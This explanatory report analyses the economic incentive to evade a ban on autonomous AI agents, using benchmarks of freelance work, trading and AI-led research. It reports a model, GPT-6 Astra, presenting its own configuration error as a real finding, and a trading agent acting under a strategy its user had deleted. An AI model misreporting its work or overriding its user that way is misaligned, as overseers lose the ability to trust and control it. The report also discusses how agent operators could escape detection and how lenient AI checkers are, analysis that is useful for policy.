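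Scores are much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks from their own work, and experts compare the AI's result with a professional's. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74 percent of these comparisons. That figure may already be out of date. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. The 74 percent is also not the success rate in the formula, because a result that loses the comparison can still be usable and one that wins can contain an expensive mistake.

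The two tests give such different results partly because they cover different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own test include a lot of design, audio and video, and the AI has to deliver the complete job.

A third test shows what a little human help adds. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, tested AI on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs from the site. Expert freelancers divided each job into 5 to 20 requirements and graded the AI's work against them. A job counted as complete only if the work met every requirement the experts had labeled critical or important. When the AI failed, it could try again using the grader's comments.

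| Model | AI alone | After one round of human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

With feedback, the AI completed roughly one in five of the jobs it had first failed. Some of that improvement may have come from the second attempt itself, because the researchers did not test retries without feedback. The models date from 2025 and had no web access, so the success rates are low by current standards. The differences between kinds of work will probably last longer. Working alone, Claude completed 68 percent of the software jobs but only 17 percent of the translations.

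Yi and colleagues considered people working alone only in a simulation of costs, and did not have them do the same jobs. In the simulation, AI alone is best for low-value jobs, AI with human feedback for more valuable ones, and people alone for the most valuable. For Claude, a round of feedback raised the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points. If a round costs $50, a gain of that size pays for itself only on jobs worth more than about $435. This pattern is unhelpful to an evader, because unreviewed work is most attractive on jobs where there is little money to gain.

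The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Without a reviewer, an error like that could enter a published report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

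Partial-credit scores can make AI look closer to working without review than it is. To get a job with ten independent requirements entirely right 97 percent of the time, an AI has to meet each requirement 99.7 percent of the time. However, Epoch removed one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

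Removing human review will probably become worthwhile for more tasks gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It finds that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. For any one task, the incentive to drop review still appears only once AI performs well enough. But how well it must perform depends on the cost of reviews and mistakes, which varies by task, so the total incentive should build up over time.

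### What a review costs

The gap cannot exceed the cost of the review, so an agent's advantage depends on how expensive AI's work is to check. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Checking a structural calculation or a long financial model can take an expert hours. If a review in the example cost $100 instead of $50, the gap at 99 percent reliability would rise from $34 to $84, and the agent would start to save money at about 94 percent reliability instead of 97.

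Catalini and colleagues expect people who can check AI's work to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and AI is taking over those parts. A firm that no longer hires junior accountants will eventually have trouble finding senior ones to check its AI's accounts. Experts also record what they know to train AI systems, which can then replace them. If this is right, the gap will grow even if AI stops improving, because the reviewers the legal service needs will become more expensive.

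AI reviewers could reverse that trend. If a service could buy a reliable AI check for $1, an agent could save at most $1 by skipping it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI checker for the Remote Labor Index, but it was much too lenient with new models. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent, so people had rejected or would have rejected at least 65 percent of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A reviewer could discover this only by inspecting the 3D file, which AI checkers often fail to do.

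This fits an argument by Catalini and colleagues that AI checkers tend to share the blind spots of the AI whose work they check. The problem seems smaller for simpler work. On GDPval, according to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts only about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Cheap, legal checking may therefore become available first for the office work where AI is already most reliable, which would remove much of the reason to use an autonomous agent for that work.

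The formula assumes that human reviewers catch every failure, but they miss some. If they caught only half, the legal service would suffer some of the same $2,000 losses as the agent, and the agent would break even at about 94 percent reliability, just as it would if reviews cost twice as much. When people review only as a formality, they add to the legal service's costs but prevent few losses, which is nearly the best case for an evader.

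The most troubling case is when someone else bears the loss. Suppose an unnoticed failure still costs $2,000, but the firm pays only $500 of it and customers or the public pay the rest. At 90 percent reliability, the unreviewed agent then costs the firm $60, against $100 for the reviewed service. It is cheaper for the firm whenever it succeeds more than half the time. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the central market failure of an economy with AI agents. Holding firms liable for the full loss would move the reliability threshold back to 97 percent, so even without inspections, liability law can remove some of the incentive to evade a ban. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the firm, and an operator already hiding an agent will try to prevent that.

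### Why firms may stop short of full automation

The formula takes reliability as given, but a firm usually has to pay for it, and the last few points can be very expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate to make its AI. More data, larger models and more training all improve accuracy, but by less and less. Each improvement saves labor because it leaves less uncertainty for a person to resolve. The firm stops when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labor it saves, which often happens while people still do some of the task.

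The researchers applied the model to computer vision, AI that interprets images, because good data exist on the cost of accuracy in that field. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 experts about how accurate the work has to be. When a single firm had to build its own system, automation was worthwhile for only about 11 percent of the wages paid for these tasks. Most of the savings came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when one supplier could serve every firm that performs the same task, because the firms then shared the development cost.

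Partial automation is a strong competitor to agents because a firm can buy it legally. In the example, a service that is 90 percent reliable cuts the cost of a task from $400 to $100. If the firm could reach 99 percent only by spending an extra $70 per task on a better model, an unreviewed agent using that model would also cost $100 per task, and the value gap would be zero.

The firm that skips the review nevertheless has much more reason to pay for reliability. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent prevents nine failures in every hundred tasks. With a reviewer, each failure costs a $400 redo, so the improvement is worth $36 per task. Without one, each failure costs $2,000, so the improvement is worth $180. An evader might therefore pay five times as much for the same improvement in a model.

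Evaders could hardly afford to develop such a model, because they would have to work in secret and could not share the cost with thousands of customers. They would do better to use one developed for lawful services. A successful services industry would keep spending money to make its products more reliable, and each improvement would also make an illegal agent using the same model fail less often.

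The 11 percent figure is a poor guide to language models because a firm that uses one starts with a system that already performs many tasks fairly well, from a supplier that already serves many customers. Li and colleagues expect the economically viable share to be considerably larger once language models are included. They also expect partial automation to remain the cheapest choice for many tasks because, they argue, language models show the same diminishing returns.

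### Services that also run without review

The comparison so far has unfairly favored the agent, because a ban on autonomous agents would not by itself require anyone to review a bounded service's work. A firm could legally give the service a brief, let it finish and use the result unchecked. The cost of failure would then be the same as for the agent, and the $34 gap would shrink.

The time it takes to write the brief would remain. In the earlier purchasing example, the buyer spent half an hour on the brief and half an hour on the final check. If the $50 in the present example covers both equally, an unchecked service costs $55 at 99 percent reliability: $10 for the machine, $25 for the brief and $20 in expected losses. The agent costs $30, so the gap is $25. But the agent now has to work out what needs doing, and may sometimes choose wrongly. If that reduces its success rate from 99 to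 97.75 percent, the gap disappears.

A firm can also review only some of an agent's actions. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on what agents cost and accomplish, Liu and Li (2026) stress that an action can take very little computing and still do irreversible harm. Reading a database and deleting from it, for example, may take about the same amount. A service could therefore read, draft and calculate without supervision and wait for a person's approval only before it sends money or deletes records.

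Reviewing only the riskiest tasks can save a lot of money. Suppose the firm can identify the riskiest tenth of its tasks, and 80 percent of failures occur there. Reviewing only that tenth costs an average of $5 per task across all tasks. At 99 percent reliability, redoing the failures that the reviewer catches adds $3.20, and undetected failures add $4. With the $10 machine cost, the total is $22.20, compared with $30 for an unreviewed agent. The agent's owner could adopt the same arrangement, but the agent would then have no advantage beyond the brief.

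The full $34 would return if the law required a person to approve everything a service produced. Such a rule may be worth having for dangerous work, but applying it to all work would increase the reward for evading the ban.

Existing tests cannot show how large the remaining gap is, because they do not compare a bounded service with an agent that chooses its own tasks. They compare AI with professionals, or AI alone with AI that has human help, and the "agents" in them are mostly bounded services. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI receives a brief, a budget and a 24-hour limit, and stops once it delivers the work. GDPval and UpBench also give the AI a defined task. A perfect score on any of these tests would mean that a service the ban allows could do the work without a reviewer, which would weaken the case for an agent.

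In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because someone would still have to decide which tasks to do and fit the results together. Researchers could measure how much value autonomy adds by giving the same model the same job for six months, once as an agent with an open-ended goal and once as a service that works from a series of human briefs.

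### Jobs that depend on continuity

The gap between autonomous agents and bounded services should be largest in jobs where the value comes from following the same customer or property for a long time. An account manager remembers that a customer dislikes phone calls and had a bad delivery two years ago. A property manager notices that the same pipe has leaked three times. A bounded service can keep notes for its next run, but a person still has to notice when another run is needed and decide what it should do.

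The tests leave out most of this work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with people and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Yi and colleagues excluded hourly contracts and jobs with several stages, which involve more coordination and negotiation. These exclusions allow fair grading, but they remove the jobs in which an agent would have the clearest advantage.

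The length of a task alone does not seem to be the obstacle. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index was no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer. But a forty-hour animation can have a complete brief from the start, while an account manager's work in June depends on what customers did in May, which nobody could have put in a brief in January.

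Some evidence suggests that AI is weaker at such work. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models did well on GDPval when they had all the context in front of them. They appeared to do less well in many occupations that involve building relationships slowly, working out what a client really wants, or making judgments that go beyond the data. The models were GPT-5 and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better. Even so, the jobs with the largest potential gap are probably among the last in which agents will be reliable enough to realize it.

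Mistakes are also more expensive in continuous work, because they can persist. Suppose a bounded service does the search-ranking job that Mazeika and colleagues left out. It edits a website each month, and an employee spends $100 worth of time reviewing the results and writing the next brief. An unsupervised agent would save that time, worth $1,200 a year. But suppose each month also brings a 1 percent chance of a bad decision that costs $1,000 a month until somebody notices it. With monthly checks, the expected loss is $120 a year. If nobody checks until the end of the year, a mistake in January costs twelve times as much as one in December, and the expected loss is $780. The extra $660 reduces the agent's net advantage to $540. If the chance of a bad decision is 2 percent a month, the agent does worse than the service.

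The agent becomes more attractive with a little supervision. If the employee reviews its work every three months, at $100 per review, the firm still saves $800 a year on reviews compared with the monthly service. At a 1 percent monthly chance of a bad decision, the expected loss is $120 a year higher, which leaves a net saving of $680. At 2 percent, the net saving is $560. The agent might also earn more by reacting to a fall in traffic within hours instead of waiting for the next brief.

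The permitted length of a brief is therefore one of the most important details of a ban. If the law let a service run for three months on the instruction "improve the site's ranking", with a fixed budget and end date, the service could do nearly everything the agent does here under the same quarterly supervision, and an evader would gain almost none of the $680. If every brief had to end within a day, an employee would have to write a new one every morning, and the reward for running an agent in secret would be many times larger.

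## Trading: large private profits, small difference from permitted software

A trading agent could earn more than a lawful service within days, while an agent that manages customer accounts might need a year. The trading agent needs an account, a data feed and some starting money, but few staff and no customers, and its output is money. Hadfield and Koh give the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Unlike that agent, a trading agent would not need to sell products.

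Legal trading software already does a great deal without human approval, so banned agents may add little value over it, even though the large profits make trading look like the strongest temptation to break a ban.

### What a legal trading program can do alone

A simple trading program follows a fixed strategy, such as buying a stock when it falls a set distance below its recent average and selling when it recovers. It is a bounded service because it can place thousands of orders that nobody sees beforehand, but only within its owner's limits on which markets it trades in, how much money it can use and how much it may lose before it shuts down.

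An agent would also search for new strategies and be free to change its aims, for example by switching from stocks to electricity contracts when stocks stop being profitable. But a service can do much of the searching. A trader could ask one to test 500 possible signals on ten years of prices by Friday, then choose which to use. The agent saves the trader the time spent asking and choosing.

The value of that time depends on how long a strategy stays profitable. Suppose a strategy earns the same amount every day until rivals copy it, and the legal trader must wait one day for a person to approve it, while an agent starts at once. The delay costs the legal trader 1 percent of the profit if the strategy lasts 100 days and 20 percent if it lasts five.

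### The race to react first

Latency arbitrage is a large source of trading profit that economists have measured especially well. Traders compete to react first to public news. If the price of US stock-index futures jumps in Chicago, some offers to sell related funds and stocks elsewhere become too cheap, and the first trader to accept them makes a nearly certain profit.

Ordinary market data show who won such a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. These 2.2 billion messages also show who lost, because they include the exchange's replies to traders who tried to accept or cancel an offer too late. The paper counts a race when several traders acted on the same stock at the same price at almost the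 same moment, and some succeeded while others failed. It values each race by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterward.

A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and races made up 22 percent of trading volume. The winner usually beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but races totalled roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimate about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, excluding futures, bonds and currencies.

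Six firms won 82 percent of the races. If profits were proportional to wins, those firms would collect about £49 million of the British total, or £8 million each on average, before paying for their microwave links, special hardware and engineers. The other firms would share about £11 million.

Autonomy adds almost nothing to these profits. A language model cannot respond in ten millionths of a second, so only a fast, fixed program can win these races. The same program can compete for each new opportunity. An agent might design a slightly better program, but a permitted service could do that too.

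### Why a good strategy cannot absorb unlimited money

Slower strategies leave more time for thought, but they run into the limits of market capacity. Buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, so each additional dollar in a strategy earns less. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, builds this into a simulated stock market. The price moves against the trader by the stock's daily volatility, roughly the size of a normal daily price change, multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. If the trader pays this cost when buying and again when selling, the profit on a trade is

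profit = Q × (e − 2σ × √(Q/V))

where Q is the size of the trade, e is the predicted gain after fixed costs, σ (sigma) is daily volatility and V is daily trading volume. Suppose a strategy predicts a gain of 0.6 percent on a stock with 2 percent volatility and a daily volume of $100 million.

| Size of trade | Cost of moving the price | Gain left over | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.4% × ½ = 0.2% | 0.4% | $1,000 |
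| $1 million | 0.4% | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| $2.25 million | 0.6% | none | none |
| $4 million | 0.8% | −0.2% | −$8,000 |

A trader with $1 billion can earn no more from this opportunity than one with $1 million. The rich trader can look for similar opportunities in other stocks, but their number is limited.

A small advantage over legal software could be worth a lot in trading. Under the same formula, the highest possible profit rises with the cube of the predicted gain, because a better prediction earns more per dollar and also supports a larger trade. If an agent could find trades with a predicted gain of 0.66 percent instead of 0.6 percent, its maximum profit would be 33 percent higher.

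But traders with the same idea have to share the capacity. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied a fleet of 3,505 agents, all running on the same AI model, that traded cryptocurrency tokens with their users' real money. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. An evader whose agent runs on a popular model may find that many others have already made the same trades.

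### How AI traders compare with ordinary software

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between AI agents and conventional trading software. Ten language-model agents traded Chinese stocks in a simulation of 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026. Each agent chose which data to look up and what to buy, and paid trading costs. The researchers hid company names and dates so that the models could not rely on memorized outcomes. The best agent gained 85.3 percent, and its largest fall along the way was 24 percent. The best of 18 conventional prediction models trained on earlier prices gained 86.6 percent, with a largest fall of 7 percent.

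Half of the ten agents beat the Chinese stock index, which rose 36.9 percent. But most of their gains came from the rising market and from broad investing styles, such as buying recent winners. After Zhu and colleagues removed those effects, nine of the ten agents had lost money through their choice of individual stocks.

Wang found much the same in the United States, in 91 runs of six models that traded 56 large stocks. The simulated periods were a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. No run had an excess return, or "alpha", statistically distinguishable from zero after accounting for trading costs and the effects of market and style, and the average alpha was −2.3 percent a year. In 2026 a simple rule that follows price trends made 19.0 percent and an S&P 500 index fund made 12.1 percent, while no model averaged more than 8.1 percent. The agents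 lost less than the index in 2022, mainly because they held so much cash.

Wang tested small and mid-size models, so stronger ones might do better. Barton and colleagues found no sign of that when they gave three models the same 416 recorded trading situations. Claude Fable 5's decisions were not measurably better than those of a Chinese model that cost about one twenty-fifth as much to run.

Results with live prices are worse. In the token-trading fleet, only 16.2 percent of the agents ended the 21 days with a profit, although a fee of 2.3 percent per trade made profits hard to earn. From June to August 2026, Barton and colleagues also followed a second fleet, which traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money. By late July it had lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41 percent of their completed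 trades, compared with 50 percent for human retail traders on the same exchange.

Fixed rules that sold automatically after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved this fleet's average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, though not enough to make the fleet profitable. Long memory sometimes did harm, although it should be one of an agent's advantages over a service. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

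Most other live tests have been short, with mixed but generally poor results:

- In Alpha Arena, a contest with real money that ended in November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, two made a profit and the other four lost between 42 and 59 percent.
- Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 models for 50 days on US stocks and on Polymarket, a site for betting on events. The models that people rated highest as chatbots were not the best traders. The test did not deduct trading costs.
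- *AI-Trader* (2025) covered American stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. Most agents had poor returns and managed risk badly.

Two results favor AI. In *StockBench* (2025), which used four months of prices from after the models' training, most models beat the 0.4 percent return from buying and holding the stocks, and several made more than 2 percent. JPMorgan found that eight agents beat a standard mix of stocks and bonds and the bank's own rules-based model, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026).

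Historical simulations can overstate a trading strategy's returns. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32 percent per trade when the simulation matched news to prices by date. But many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, and when the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07 percent. Models may also have memorized price moves from the test period. One of Wang's models, given no data, was right 75 percent of the time about whether individual stocks rose or fell in 2022.

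### What short tests cannot show

Luck has a large effect on all these results. Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Barton and colleagues found that moving an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

In Wang's tests, an agent's excess return over about a year of trading had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have to beat its benchmark by about 14 points for the result to be distinguishable from luck. At that precision, confirming an advantage of 5 points a year would take more than eight years. Over four months the standard error would be about 4 points, so *StockBench*'s difference between 2 percent and 0.4 percent is very weak evidence of a real advantage.

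The poor results therefore do not rule out a modest advantage for agents, which would be worth a lot of money on a large account. But an evader would also be unsure whether that advantage exists. They would see profits and losses quickly, but could need years of evidence to show that an illegal agent trades better than legal software.

Like the tests of freelance work, the trading tests leave out most of what autonomy would add. The agents chose from a fixed list of investments on a schedule someone else set. None spent months inventing strategies and moving between markets as it saw fit. Jay Azhang, whose company runs Alpha Arena, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that handing a language model money and letting it go is "not a thing yet". St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* that professional traders agree, citing the risk of rogue agents and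 the value of human relationships, though these traders also have an interest in protecting their jobs.

### Profit taken from other traders

Even a very profitable trading agent might add little to the economy. If an evader makes £2 by winning a race to accept an out-of-date offer, and another firm would have accepted it a few microseconds later, society gains practically nothing. The £2 comes from the trader who made the offer, and traders who make offers protect themselves from such losses by charging everyone slightly more. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent.

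Some trading is more useful. A trader who discovers that a company is in trouble moves its share price closer to its real value, which helps investors put their money elsewhere. But the trader's profit can be far larger than the benefit of having the correct price an hour earlier. The private gain from a trading agent can therefore greatly exceed what society loses by banning it. Growth models like Sytsma's, which count only output, would miss most of that incentive.

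Governments could reduce part of the incentive without finding any agents. If exchanges collected orders for a brief interval and then processed them together, an approach called frequent batch auctions, traders would no longer profit from being a few microseconds faster. This would not affect profits from better predictions.

### The records that traders leave

Trading agents are unusually easy to trace because they have to act through brokers and exchanges. Every message in the London data, including failed attempts to trade, has the sender's user ID and a precise time. Britain's financial regulator obtained all of this data with a legal request.

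The records show which account traded, but not whether a person, a fixed program or an agent made the decision. To find out, regulators could require traders to keep their programs and the data those programs received. Wang replayed the stored answers from all 91 runs and reproduced every trade. An inspector could do the same with a registered trading program and ask for an explanation of any trade the program would not have made.

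This would work less well for cryptocurrency. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of cryptocurrency investment agents, found that the ones funded through users' own wallets are hard to observe because their activity is scattered and there is no public fund to audit.

An evader could also have the agent search for strategies in secret but never trade. The owner would then put the rules it found into an ordinary, registered program. Every trade would pass the inspector's test, because only the research would be illegal.

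## Research: what agents add, and how briefly they need to run

An evader who uses an agent only for research needs just a finding from it, such as a trading rule, a proof, a molecule design or a better way to train AI. The agent can work without customers, staff or a brokerage account, and may need to run for only a few days.

Research on AI needs a separate estimate from other research because its results can improve the agents that do it. A better training method produces a better research agent, which may find the next method sooner. A theorem about fluids or a new enzyme has no comparable effect on the agent that found it.

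### Findings that took days

In September 2026 OpenAI used roughly 10,000 AI agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Credit is disputed because OpenAI started after hearing rumors about related work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and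 Levent Alpöge, though it denies having seen any of it.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that. The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, which is too little to motivate anyone to break the law to win it this way.

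Anthropic's search for enzymes was smaller and shorter. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so their value was also unknown.

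In a third project, Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have historically needed months for each target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude chose where on the target to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates. In one version of the test, it had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running the whole time. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the computing costs at most $37,500, which a small company could pay out of an ordinary research budget.

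### Whether the work needed an agent

All three projects look more like large bounded services than agents with open-ended goals. People set the question beforehand, and the work stopped when the system produced an answer or ran out of time.

OpenAI described what its staff did during the Navier–Stokes run. Staff chose the problems and told separate groups of agents to look for a proof or a disproof. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the new result, and later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass good ideas between groups.

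Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* describes the agents as largely autonomous, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents chose the mathematical steps and people made a handful of decisions about where to put the effort. A services world could reproduce this with a new brief at each stage. An autonomous agent would have made those decisions too, and its advantage would be whatever time it saved or judgment it added.

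The time saved by not waiting for people's decisions is usually worth little. Suppose those decisions delayed the proof by a total of 30 hours, which is probably an overestimate, since the agents kept working in the meantime. A discovery that earns $10 million a year loses about $34,000 by arriving 30 hours late. The exception is a race in which only the first to finish gets the reward, as with a patent. OpenAI believed it was in such a race, and had offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement because it thought they had already solved the same problem.

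A strict law could still have forbidden the run. OpenAI added agents during the run and switched them to a newer version of the model, so the resources were not fixed. A legislator may also want to prevent 10,000 agents from dividing work among themselves for 88 hours. Limiting each service to one agent or one day would widen the gap, as very short briefs would in office work.

OpenAI's next release needed a much simpler setup. In October it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Answering a single prompt is about as bounded as a service can be. The 372 problems were only about 9 percent of the total, but they still represent a great deal of mathematics.

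A low success rate is tolerable in mathematics because a wrong proof is often easy to detect. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026), which promotes such checking. The others are riskier. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where verification is relatively fast. In those areas, an agent gains little by skipping human review because results can be checked automatically. Where verification is slow, as in a drug trial, an illegal agent has to wait as long for the results as human researchers do.

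Agents could have a clearer advantage in a long research program, where each result changes what is worth trying next and it is sometimes best to abandon the original question. A person directing services would have to follow the work closely to make these decisions. The 2026 discoveries don't show how agents would perform in such a program, because none took more than a few days.

The cost of general research allows a rough estimate of what agents could add. American companies, universities and government agencies spend around $1 trillion a year on research and development, about 3.5 percent of the country's output. Suppose bounded services could do everything except choose questions and redirect projects, and those decisions took 5 percent of the budget. Agents could then save at most $50 billion a year more than the services, much less than the $760 billion in the earlier example about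 office work. The 5 percent is invented, and a method based on cost misses the value of discoveries that people directing services would never make. It also doesn't show who benefits, and the discoverer usually keeps only a small part of an innovation's value.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence about AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

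METR's main public measurement of progress uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

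METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to make the final model, is not the cause. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

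The value gap depends as much on the kind of AI as on the size of the acceleration. According to a summary of the assessment by Globaia, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". The doubling therefore mostly measures the value of assistants and bounded services. If a ban on agents left those legal in AI laboratories, most of the acceleration seen so far would remain, and an evader would now gain very little.

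Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each was on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

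The 26 percent refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise, which is close to a bounded service. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above the level where people and AI collaborate, and none of it reached AL5. The rating is rough because Claude was judging Claude, and because a task with many entries in the records may matter little to the final model.

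The share of work that AI leads is also only a partial measure of how much AI speeds up the work. By Amdahl's law, if that 26 percent took no time, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To double the speed, AI must also be helping a great deal with the work that people still lead.

Whether AI can take over that remaining work depends partly on how well it judges what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on an internal test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose quickly, from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This test is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of what an agent would add in AI research. But choosing one good step is easier than choosing hundreds in a row, because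 an early mistake can misdirect all the later work.

### Broad automation or better AI research

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether most of the value lies in AI research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of it will come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. In their view, research and development has contributed only a modest part of past growth. They also think research takes so many different skills that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too, so AI would not have to automate research before it affected the economy.

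Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects much more from the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the researchers, who then improve it faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this plausible and points out that forecasters had been too cautious. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

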